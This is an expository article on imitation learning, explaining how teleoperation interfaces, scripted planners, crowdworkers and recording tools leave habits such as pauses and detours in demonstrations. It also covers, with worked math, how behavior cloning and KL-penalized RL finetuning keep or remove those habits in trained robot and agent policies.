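# How the way demonstrations are collected shapes the habits of trained policies

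## What a demonstration records besides the task

Imitation learning methods train robots and software agents from examples. A person or program performs a task while a computer logs what happens, and engineers then train a model to act the same way in similar circumstances. They don't have to write rules for folding a shirt, for example, or design a score that rewards folding it well. But the model learns from everything in the log, including parts unrelated to the task.

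In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which collects robot data on an industrial scale, describes an ordinary grasp. An operator steers a robot arm while watching a delayed video feed, and the gripper overshoots the object before the operator notices. The operator stops, waits for the video to catch up and steers back. The gripper then picks up the object, and the recording enters the training set as a success. Nothing in the file distinguishes the pause from the grasp. A model that copies the recording may also learn to stop just past the object and wait, even though its own video isn't delayed.

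An operator steering a robot remotely corrects errors late partly because the system adds a delay. *ExtremControl* (2026), a paper on steering humanoid robots, uses a simple model in which this delay is the sum of the time a command takes to reach the robot, the processing time, the response time of the slowest body part the task needs, and the time the video takes to come back. It puts the delay of many existing systems near 200 milliseconds. That is about as long as a typical human reaction, so the operator takes roughly twice the usual time to respond to an error.

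### How copying works

A *policy* is the trained model that chooses an action from what it observes. An *observation* might be two camera images and a robot's current joint angles, and an *action* might be a command to move the gripper a centimeter to the left or, for an agent on a desktop computer, a click. A *trajectory* is a sequence of observations and actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded for a policy to copy, and the *demonstrator* is the person or program that produced it. A *rollout* is one run of the trained policy acting on its own.

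The simplest way to copy a demonstrator is *behavior cloning*, which trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as a regression problem: collect demonstrations, choose a model, and adjust the model until its outputs match the logged actions. Nobody has to specify a reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a version that first splits every trajectory into individual state-action pairs, then trains on small batches of them. If a robot logs fifteen pairs a second, a two-second pause becomes thirty training examples in which the correct action is to hold still.

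*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how many current policies take in a few recent frames and predict a short run of actions at a time. These policies are still trained to reproduce whatever the demonstrator did, even though, as the paper notes, several action sequences may suit one observation. If the task is to move a cup, for example, it fixes where the cup must end up but leaves the path, the speed and the number of stops open. A cloned policy probably picks these up from the demonstrator's habits.

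Engineers may train a cloned policy further with reinforcement learning, a step called *RL finetuning*, in which the policy learns from a score on its own attempts. This tends to weaken habits that lower the score but may leave other habits in place.

### Who demonstrates, and through what

In *teleoperation*, a person controls a real or simulated robot through an interface while a computer records the data. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) describes two common interfaces. With a virtual-reality controller, the operator holds down a button to make the gripper follow their hand. Releasing the button stops the robot, so the operator can move their hand back to a comfortable position. A SpaceMouse, a knob that sits on the desk, works more like a joystick and sets the gripper's direction and speed. The paper compares both with kinesthetic teaching, in which the person takes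 hold of the arm and moves it through the task. Because the arm is passive, there are no commands to log, so the researchers replay the motion afterwards to compute them. The actions in the dataset are therefore reconstructions, which can be inaccurate when the arm has to press on something.

The interface also limits which behaviors people can demonstrate. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Imitation Learning* that holding an exact orientation, or turning a wrist joint through several full revolutions, can be trivial for the robot but hard to demonstrate on most interfaces.

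Operators can act on information that the robot's cameras don't capture. The teleoperation system in *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave operators no sense of touch, so they watched contact-heavy tasks from the side and knew the weights in advance when sorting identical-looking objects of 50 and 350 grams. The policy had to learn from their actions without the side view or being told the objects' weights.

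A *scripted planner* is a program that computes demonstrations by rule or search, often from information the policy will not have. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes planners that produced 1.7 million simulated trajectories. For each object, the software loads a set of precomputed grasps, removes those that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach, and picks the best of the rest. In a pick-and-place task, the tabletop arm then moves through a fixed sequence of phases, including the approach, lift, release and return home. If the object slips, the planner goes back to the first phase, and after more than three retries the software discards the episode. Planners also pause on a schedule. The gripper takes half a second to close, and the arm then stays still for another tenth of a second so that the grip can settle.

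The log from these planners holds images, joint positions and several versions of each command. It also holds facts that a simulator can supply exactly, such as where every object is and which phase the planner is in. The policy for the tabletop arm gets two camera views, the joint angles and an instruction.

The difference in knowledge is larger in driving simulators. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examines a planner that knows the exact position and speed of other vehicles, including ones that the student policy's sensors cannot see. The planner also follows a dense route, while the student gets a single target point. When the planner brakes for a hidden car, the student's data show a car braking for no visible reason. The *imitation gap* is the loss that arises when the demonstrator acts on information the policy cannot observe. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a demonstrator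 can perform a task well without teaching it well.

A *crowdworker* is a person paid per task through an online platform to produce demonstrations or text. Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022), in *Habitat-Web*, put simulated houses in a web browser and hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a virtual robot through them by keyboard. A worker reads an instruction such as "Find and go to chair", sees the robot's first-person color view, and moves in steps of a quarter of a meter or turns of 30 degrees. When the worker submits the task, a server stores the sequence of keyboard actions along with the states of the robot and the objects. The policy also receives depth and position readings, which the worker lacks. For comparison, the team wrote a planner that uses the map to take the shortest route to the nearest view of the target.

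Some demonstrators are both teleoperators and crowdworkers. In *RoboTurk* (2018), remote workers steer a simulated arm by moving a smartphone while they watch a video stream. The crowdsourcing platform in *TeachAnything* (2026) accepts keyboard and mouse input or hand gestures. Teleoperation describes how people control the robot and crowdwork describes how they are employed, and either could affect the data.

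Recording software also affects what a demonstration contains, most clearly for *language agents*, language models that act over many steps, for example in a web browser, on a desktop or in a code base. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, recruited crowdworkers and annotation companies to record everyday computer use. Their tool captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a machine-readable outline of what is on the screen. It then compresses the log by keeping only the start and end of each mouse movement and joining consecutive key presses into a string. The logged actions therefore contain almost no trace of a cursor that wandered before clicking, and a policy can't copy hesitations that were deleted from its training data. A language model afterwards writes the reasoning for each human step, which may add the model's own habits to the data.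 *CUA-Suite* (2026) instead keeps continuous video at 30 frames a second with full cursor traces.

### Style, skill, strategy and noise

A *style signature* is a measurable regularity in behavior that comes from how someone made the demonstrations, not from what the task requires. Possible examples are the number of pauses per minute and the share of time the arm moves along only one axis. Researchers can test whether a regularity is a style signature by changing the interface or the demonstrator, keeping the task the same, and checking whether the regularity changes.

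Skill, meaning how quickly and reliably the demonstrator completes the task, is separate from habit. A planner can be very reliable and still halt for a tenth of a second after every grasp. Strategy is a choice about how to solve the task, such as searching the living room before the bathroom, and a person with a different keyboard would have the same reasons to make it. Random noise has no pattern, so a tremor that pushes the gripper left as often as right tends to cancel out over many demonstrations, while a pause that every operator makes at the same point does not.

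Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, argue that researchers have filed too much under noise. They studied passers-by who used a game controller to make a robot arm pour toppings onto ice cream, and they sorted the non-optimal behavior into four types:

- Exploration: trying out several kinds of movement, often at the start, without advancing the task.
- Mistake: a run of one kind of movement that contributes nothing or does harm.
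- Pause: a second without any input.
- Alignment: back-and-forth movement that leaves the arm closer to its target.

They also identify a control pattern, the tendency to move along one axis at a time. They attribute it to the controller, which gives each axis its own button or stick, to the extra mental effort of working several together, and to limits on human reactions and perception that a program doesn't have.

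The style of a demonstration can't always be separated cleanly from the task. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) cites an older list by Kaiser and colleagues that gives five sources of suboptimality: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, scenarios too limited to generalize from, and a wrong intention. Only some of these are matters of style, since someone who misunderstood the goal has demonstrated the wrong task.

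### Habits worth keeping

Demonstrators often acted deliberately, and may have had good reason, even where the engineers did not intend the resulting habits. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), the study that first collected the ice cream demonstrations, describes participants who shook the jar a little to check that the gripper held it. It concludes that human demonstrations are "noisy" in a meaningful way.

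Looking around is the hardest habit to classify. The crowdworkers in Ramrakhya and colleagues' study peek into rooms and turn on the spot to get a panoramic view. This makes their routes longer than the shortest path, but only a planner that already knows where the target object is can take that path. A policy without a map has to search. Turning on the spot is a sound way to do that, though it would be pointless for a robot that has the floor plan. Whether a habit counts as a style signature therefore depends partly on the policy's sensors, so watching the demonstrator isn't enough to decide.

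One reasonable way to check whether a robot has learned to test its grip by shaking a jar is to see whether the result changes what it does next. If the jar slips, a robot that has learned the test will tighten its grip, while one that has learned only the motion will carry on regardless.

Engineers sometimes want to keep the fumbling in demonstrations as well. *MolmoB0T* keeps failed grasps in the data if a retry succeeds, and samples the retries at three times the usual weight during training, because a policy trained without dropped objects has no example of picking one up again. The Maniformer team takes a similar approach, keeping motions that gather information, together with the observations that justify them, and improving the control system to reduce motions that compensate for its flaws.

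### The interface as a modifier

Sagheb and Losey start from the hypothesis that all of a person's demonstrations try to convey one underlying policy, which noisy inputs and slips such as overshooting obscure. Li and colleagues give the obscuring a definite place in the process. A human demonstrator, they observe, has no direct access to the robot's action space. The person's own policy has to pass through the control interface first, and the dataset contains what comes out:

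$$(s, a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_{\mathcal{H}}(s), \rho)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathcal{H}}(s)$ is what the person would do in state $s$, $\rho$ describes how the environment responds, and $\phi_x$ is the modifier for interface $x$. The policy trains on the pair $(s, a)$. Their example is a joystick, which makes it easy to move in straight lines.

Suppose an operator wants to move the gripper to a cup 30 centimeters to the right and 40 centimeters ahead. By hand, the natural path is the 50-centimeter diagonal. An operator who uses a joystick to move one axis at a time goes right, then forward, and covers 70 centimeters with a corner in the middle. The intention is the same, but behavior cloning trains the policy only on the 70-centimeter path, and nothing in the data marks the corner as a result of the joystick.

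To isolate $\phi_x$ in a fair comparison, an experimenter has to change the interface while holding $\pi_{\mathcal{H}}$ as steady as possible. Li and colleagues trained their policies on data from a single demonstrator who had practiced equally on every interface. The demonstrator switched interfaces every ten trajectories and marked the starting positions.

However, the formula oversimplifies the problem. People adapt their plans to their tools, so $\pi_{\mathcal{H}}$ itself can depend on $x$. An operator who knows that the video lags, for example, will probably plan slower movements. The formula also makes the person's choice a function of the state $s$. If $s$ stands for what the robot recorded, an operator who leans over to look from the side is acting on information that $s$ leaves out. This hidden knowledge is a separate problem from distortion by the interface, and a better joystick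 does not solve it.

### What could count as evidence

A trained policy does not necessarily keep a habit that appears in its demonstrations, and different kinds of evidence could establish different things about whether it does.

Researchers can use theory to work out which habits a perfect copier would reproduce and under what conditions a reward would remove them, but not how strong the effect is in a real robot with limited data. Studies of recordings can show that a habit exists, how common it is and where in the task it occurs, but they don't test whether a policy trained on those recordings reproduces it.

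In a controlled experiment, the experimenter varies how the demonstrations are collected, trains a policy on each set, and compares the rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, hold the model architecture and the amount of data constant so that they can attribute a difference in driving to the demonstrations. The experimenter can then compute a *retention ratio*, the change in a behavior measure in the policy divided by the change in the same measure in its demonstrations. If detours lengthen the demonstrated path by 20 centimeters and the policy's path grows by 10, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio holds for the task and model tested, and applying it to others is a guess. Comparisons between crowdworkers and planners are harder to interpret because the two differ in the information they have as well as in how they move.

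Someone who didn't train a policy can often only audit it, which means checking the finished policy for a particular habit. An audit can show that a robot hesitates before every grasp, but finding out where the hesitation came from requires the demonstrations or a second policy trained on different ones.

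## Why copying keeps habits, and when reward removes them

Behavior cloning keeps habits because its training objective depends only on what the demonstrators did, not on whether it helped. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, give the standard loss, which for a policy that acts on observations is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

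Here $D$ is the set of recorded pairs, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on the recorded actions.

### Copying the demonstrators' mixture

Take one observation $o$ that comes up many times in the data, and let $q(a \mid o)$ be the fraction of those times that the demonstrators chose action $a$. The average loss at $o$ splits into two parts:

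$$-\sum_a q(a \mid o)\log \pi(a \mid o) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the demonstrators' actions are, and training can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy is from $q$. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $\pi = q$. With several operators, $q$ is a mixture:

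$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \sum_k P(k \mid o)\,\pi_k(a \mid o)$$

where $\pi_k$ is operator $k$'s own way of acting and $P(k \mid o)$ is the share of the examples at $o$ that came from operator $k$. Useful and useless habits enter on the same terms.

Suppose six operators record equal amounts of data. Two are hesitant and pause before a grasp with probability 0.6, while the other four are brisk and pause with probability 0.05. The best memoryless policy, one that sees only the current observation, pauses with probability

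$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.05}{6} \approx 0.23$$

None of the six people pauses at that rate. The rate assumes the policy samples its actions. A policy that always takes the most likely action would never pause, since going ahead has a probability of 77%. If training instead minimizes the squared error of a speed command, the policy outputs the average command and approaches the object at 77% of normal speed, a speed nobody demonstrated.

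The weights $P(k \mid o)$ depend on the number of training examples, not the number of people, so slow operators can have more influence because their longer demonstrations supply more examples. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated task in which an arm places a square nut on a rod. Demonstrations from two inexperienced operators lasted 1.93 times as long on average as those from two experienced ones. With equal numbers of demonstrations from each pair, the standard sampling method took 66% of its training sequences from the inexperienced pair.

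Engineers can change how much each demonstrated step counts in training. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) trains a navigation policy with extra weight on steps where the action differs from the one before. This kind of weighting makes the many identical steps inside a long pause count for less and its start and end count for more.

Mixing styles can also make a policy less competent. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, Guo and colleagues found that policies trained on the experienced pair's demonstrations succeeded in 57% of attempts, those trained on the inexperienced pair's in 52%, and those trained on an equal mix of the two in only 47%. They also found that a mixed set needs about 13% more demonstrations to reach a given success rate than the separate value of each group would predict. Drawing every demonstration equally often did not remove this excess.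 One explanation they consider is that operators who work at different speeds supply different actions for the same input.

### Why habits can arrive in bundles

A memoryless policy chooses each action without any record of its earlier ones, while a policy with memory can use its own earlier behavior as evidence of which operator it is imitating, even if nobody labeled the operators.

Suppose the hesitant operators also take a detour early in the task with probability 0.8, against 0.1 for the brisk ones. If the policy has just made the detour, the share of matching examples that come from hesitant operators is

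$$\frac{2 \times 0.8}{2 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.1} = 0.8$$

The chance of a pause is then $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.49$. After a run without the detour it is only about 10%. Averaged over all runs, the policy still pauses 23% of the time, but the two habits now appear together. They coincide in 16% of its runs, as in the demonstrations, whereas a memoryless policy would combine them in only 8%. (These figures assume that each operator decides on the detour and the pause independently.)

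An engineer who sees a detour has some reason to check for pauses, although the detour doesn't cause the pause and removing one from the demonstrations won't necessarily remove the other. A policy without memory could show the same pattern if the detour left a visible trace, such as an arm approaching from an unusual side.

Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors*, distinguish variety at each step from variety across whole trajectories. One of their datasets has 50 demonstrations of each of two routes through a maze, which meet at a middle checkpoint and then separate. A cloned policy without memory has no record of which side it came from, so at the checkpoint it should pick either exit with equal probability. About half of its runs would then join the start of one route to the end of the other, even though each individual choice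 appears in the demonstrations.

Policies that predict a sequence of actions at a time fall between these cases. They can follow a single operator's style within one sequence, but without memory of earlier steps they may switch styles when they predict the next sequence.

### When the demonstrator knew more

Hidden information leads to the same kind of averaging. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, consider an expert that sees the full state $s$ and a student that sees only $o = f(s)$, where $f$ removes some of the information. The student minimizes

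$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[-\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid f(s))\right]$$

Now group together all the states that look the same to the student. Within a group, $\log \pi(a \mid o)$ has one value for each action, so only the expert's probabilities vary and the expectation applies to them alone. The loss for the group becomes

$$-\sum_a \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_E(a \mid s) \mid f(s) = o\right]\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

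This has the same form as the loss for the operators, so the same argument gives the minimum:

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_E(a \mid s) \mid f(s) = o\right]$$

The clone learns the expert's action averaged over everything the clone can't observe. If a planner brakes for cars the clone can't see, and one in ten identical-looking views hides such a car, the best clone brakes in 10% of those views, regardless of whether a car is there.

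The averaged policy can be much worse than the best policy for the student. In a thought experiment by Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. The first needs a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the three unlocked doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the expert is told which is which. The expert always opens the door that gives 2, so a student that copies it opens one of the unlocked doors at random and gets −2/3 on average. A student with the code could get 1 every time without knowing which unlocked door is the right one, but no demonstration contains the code.

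*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) attributes the imitation gap to missing exploration. The student needs to explore, but a fully informed expert never demonstrates this.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for there to be no gap: once the student's observation is known, nothing else the teacher sees affects the teacher's action. If the teacher acts differently in two states that look identical to the student, no amount of training can bring the imitation loss to zero. A teacher can therefore know more than the student without causing harm, provided it doesn't act on the extra knowledge.

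They also cite a bound on how much return the student loses. If the policy mismatch is at most $\varepsilon$, rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and future rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The bound is very loose for long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns of any two policies differ by at most $200R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00005.

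### Causal confusion and the long pause

Giving a clone more information can make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A driving model's camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking go together in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model fails to brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the same model drives well. *Causal confusion* is the mistake of relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it.

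A policy's record of its own past can act like the brake light. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the policy with this input predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. They also reproduced results from a driving simulator, where a policy with access to its past positions had a better prediction score than one without (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance on the previous action the copycat problem.

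Copying can turn short pauses into long ones. Suppose every pause in the data lasts 30 steps, or two seconds at 15 steps a second. After a step of holding still, the next action is to hold still in 29 cases out of 30. A policy that chooses each action from its previous one alone therefore leaves a pause with probability 1/30 at each step. Its pauses still average 30 steps, but about 13% last more than 60. If the policy always takes the most likely action, it never leaves a pause. The operator had a reason to resume, such as the video catching up, but the policy has learned to ignore such cues or can't see them.

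Cars can get stuck the same way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem" in which the policy associates low speed with not accelerating, because a stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped in the next moment. The policy then stops too often and has trouble restarting.

Robot arms also idle. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports long periods of little movement, particularly where the demonstrations contain small actions. In the nut task, Guo and colleagues counted a pause whenever the gripper moved at less than two centimeters a second for at least half a second. Inexperienced operators paused for an average of 8% of their time and experienced ones for 3.5%. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced group paused for 22% of the time, and those trained on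 100 from the experienced group for 8%. The gap between the groups therefore grew from 4.5 percentage points to 14, a retention ratio of about 3. The policies' half-second memory may have contributed to this. Failed runs may have too, because the figures include them and a stuck arm could sit still until the 100-second limit.

The remedy depends on the misleading cue. De Haan and colleagues train one policy that can ignore any chosen set of inputs, then try different sets in the environment and keep the one that earns the most reward. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, remove the cue instead. They train a small module to correct a larger model by imitating an operator's interventions. If the module receives the larger model's proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action and attempt the whole task itself. Withholding that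 input prevents this, but more data doesn't. They consider causal confusion in general unsolved because fixes for one case have not carried over to others.

### Small errors, limited data and limited models

The mixture formula describes a perfect copy, and real policies make errors. Belkhale and colleagues define *action divergence* as the difference between the learned policy's actions and the demonstrator's in a given state. *Transition diversity* is the variety of states that can follow, such as when the same push sends an object to slightly different places. They bound how far the states that the policy visits can drift from those in the demonstrations:

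$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_A \,\|\, \rho_E) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_A^t}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $\pi_A$ is the learned policy, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_E$ are the distributions of states they visit. In a task of 100 steps, an error at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same error at the last, because it can affect every step that follows. The expectation is over states the learned policy visits, but cloning reduces errors only in states the demonstrator visited.

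A policy with low action divergence copies its demonstrations closely, but it isn't necessarily a good policy. If it reproduces every needless pause exactly, it has no action divergence. Belkhale and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations with consistent actions because they are easier to learn, but demonstrators can also repeat a useless habit consistently.

By contrast, random noise in a scripted demonstrator's commands did only moderate harm in their experiments when the policy had enough demonstrations to average it out, but much more when it had few. Noise in the environment often helped, because it made the demonstrator respond to a wider range of situations, until the data became too sparse to cover those situations.

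The mixture formula holds exactly only if there is enough data to reveal the demonstrators' true frequencies, the model can represent the mixture, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) wrote scripts to examine performance under various conditions. The scripts mimic human demonstrations, with smooth movements, varied strategies and occasional mistakes, and can produce unlimited new data.

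Even with unlimited data, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state almost completely failed in two tasks where policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. The gap shrank when the script chose a new plan at every step, so part of the difficulty came from demonstrations in which the next action depends on an earlier plan. Giving policies a history lowered their training loss but sometimes made them perform worse, much as in the experiments on causal confusion. Larger models performed better, up to about half a billion parameters, even though the inputs were plain numbers describing the scene and not images.

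More training and more data had less predictable effects. Success often kept rising after the loss on held-out data began to worsen, and in two tasks a smaller dataset gave slightly better results than a larger one from the same source. Park and Levine suggest, but have not established, that an overfitted policy follows the stretch of a recorded demonstration most similar to its current situation. If so, it would tend to reproduce one operator's habits together rather than an average across all operators.

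Whether a policy picks up a habit can depend on the type of model. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained several types of policy on recordings in which the arm sat idle before the task began. One type, Diffusion Policy, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After the researchers trimmed the idle openings, it failed to start in 15 of 150. Two other types, ACT and π0.5, learned from the untrimmed recordings and started in all 610 attempts, though ACT's median time to start rose from 0.6 seconds with 12 demonstrations to 1.3 seconds with 200. The formula can't explain these differences, since it gives every sufficiently capable model the same target.

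### Reward with a penalty for change

RL finetuning introduces a measure of success, but engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. Let $x$ be one way of carrying out the task, $r(x)$ its reward and $\pi_0(x)$ its probability under the cloned policy. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the cloned policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a term $\lambda(\sum_x \pi(x) - 1)$ joins the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

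$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the cloned policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The formula itself is older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory in the 2000s, which researchers who finetune language models largely rediscovered.

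For two styles $A$ and $B$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a cloned policy shows a habit in 80% of its runs, which is odds of 4 to 1. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the habit costs 0.02 in reward, the new odds are $4e^{-0.2} \approx 3.3$ to 1, and the habit remains in about 77% of runs. If it costs 0.5, the odds fall to $4e^{-5} \approx 0.03$ to 1, and the habit remains in about 3%. The result depends on the cost relative to $\beta$:

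| Reward lost through the habit | Habit's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.14 | 78% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A habit that costs nothing keeps its share at every value of $\beta$. Further training can't remove it, because the optimum itself contains it.

The calculation gives each style a single fixed reward, but a style covers many possible runs, some better than others. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a step-by-step version for language models that replaces $r$ with the reward still obtainable after an action. This substitution can protect a habit. Suppose a hesitant style succeeds 90% of the time and a brisk one 92%, with a reward of 1 for success. If the failures come from unavoidable bad luck, the difference of 0.02 reduces the habit to 77%, as before. If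 they come from the policy's own later mistakes, finetuning can correct them within each style, and the habit stays at almost 80%.

### Reward without the penalty

Some teams finetune without a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. Ramrakhya and colleagues, for example, finetune the *PIRLNav* policy with a reward for success alone. Their training method limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the cloned policy. Without the penalty, the ideal policy would drop any habit that lowers the return even slightly.

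How quickly that happens is another matter. If a policy uses a habit with probability $p$ and adjusts the log-odds of using it, the slope of the expected return is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}})$$

At $p = 0.8$, the slope is −0.08 if the habit lowers the reward by 0.5, and −0.0032 if it lowers the reward by 0.02. The second slope is 25 times weaker and harder to distinguish from random variation in the results. The factor $p(1-p)$ also approaches zero for habits that the policy almost always shows, because it rarely tries the alternative. If the rewards are equal, the slope is zero and there is no signal for or against the habit.

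Discounting can penalize delays even if every run succeeds. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step it takes to arrive. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ten extra steps reduce the final reward by about 10%, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. A two-second pause at 15 steps a second adds 30 steps, which reduces the reward by about 26% at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 3% at $\gamma = 0.999$.

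This pressure also applies to useful habits. If testing a grip takes ten steps and a robot succeeds 80% of the time without the test, the test increases the expected discounted reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ only if it raises success above about 88%. Rewards for steady progress toward the goal can have a similar effect. Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only success, partly because earlier work had found that the more detailed rewards common in object search penalize exploration.

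Reward also can't reinforce a behavior that the policy never tries. With a penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of a full point multiplies the odds of a behavior by about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-million behavior to only about 2%. Removing the penalty removes this limit, but the policy still has to try the behavior first. In the experimental version of the four doors, the code has ten digits with three possible values each, so a random attempt has a 1 in 59,049 chance of success. The clone has learned to avoid that door, and Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting reinforcement learning from the clone is strictly worse than starting from scratch.

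## Observation: habits visible in the recordings

A cloned policy can only copy habits that recur in its demonstrations, so researchers have examined recordings to see how regularly people detour and pause.

### Forty people and an ice cream cup

For the ice cream demonstrations described in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, the researchers recruited 40 passers-by in the atrium of a university building and turned away anyone familiar with robots. Each participant practiced for up to three minutes, then had one chance to take a jar of toppings from a shelf, carry it to the cup and pour. Thirty-four succeeded. Of the six who failed, three dropped the jar on the way and two never got hold of it.

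Some movements that looked clumsy had a purpose. Fourteen participants shook the jar slightly to test the grip, and 17 poured out a few toppings first to check that the jar was above the ice cream. Others backed up a few steps to adjust the grip or the pouring position. One participant's first attempt to pour failed because of a poor grip, so the participant returned the arm to its starting position and repeated the whole task. Three of the six failures were dropped jars, which a grip test should prevent, but three drops are too few to show whether it did.

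The researchers inferred these purposes from the movements, since the robot logged only joint positions, five times a second. They also replayed each demonstration in ten parts and asked the participant what percentage of the task was complete. If the percentage stayed flat or fell, that part hadn't advanced the task, but it could have been either a useful test or wasted motion.

Demonstrators' remarks can help explain what a recording shows. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), one participant remarked while demonstrating that the gripper couldn't go down any further, and at another point said "Oops, I put the arm too far down" before raising it. Both moments might look like hesitation in a log of positions, but the first came from the robot's limits and the second from the person's mistake.

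### Counting sidetracks

Fang and colleagues labeled every departure from an efficient demonstration, which they call a sidetrack, in the same 40 recordings (they count 33 successes, not 34). A script found the pauses, and two robot experts replayed the recordings in simulation and marked explorations, mistakes and alignments. A third expert checked their labels, and the team kept only those that matched in both rounds.

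Participants averaged 14.5 sidetracks each in demonstrations of about 84 seconds, or roughly one every six seconds. The number varied widely from person to person. Sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time, and 25 of the 40 demonstrations contained at least three of the four types of sidetrack. Methods that assume a mostly optimal demonstration with occasional errors don't fit these recordings.

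However, the total includes both useful and useless behavior. None of the four types covers tests, so an annotator who followed the definitions strictly might label shaking the jar as a mistake.

Fang and colleagues argue that sidetracks cluster around changes from one phase of the task to the next, such as from approaching the jar to grasping it. They report that 52% of explorations, 59% of mistakes and 38% of pauses happened within four seconds of such a change. Whether these percentages are higher than chance depends on the width of the window. If it extends four seconds to either side, the windows around the six changes between the task's seven phases cover up to 48 of the 84 seconds, or 57%, and chance alone could produce percentages like these. If the window is four seconds wide in total, as one of their captions suggests, the windows cover at most 29% of the time and all three percentages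 are higher than chance. On another measure, 54.7% of all sidetracks fell in windows that appear to cover 40% of the time, which is modestly more than chance would predict.

Most alignments (73%) also began and ended within ten centimeters of a jar or the cup. This is less surprising, because a movement only counted as an alignment if it left the arm closer to its target.

The simplest pattern is that the participant usually used one control at a time. In the timesteps in which the arm moved, they used a single button or stick on the controller 75% of the time, two 12% of the time, and three 10% of the time.

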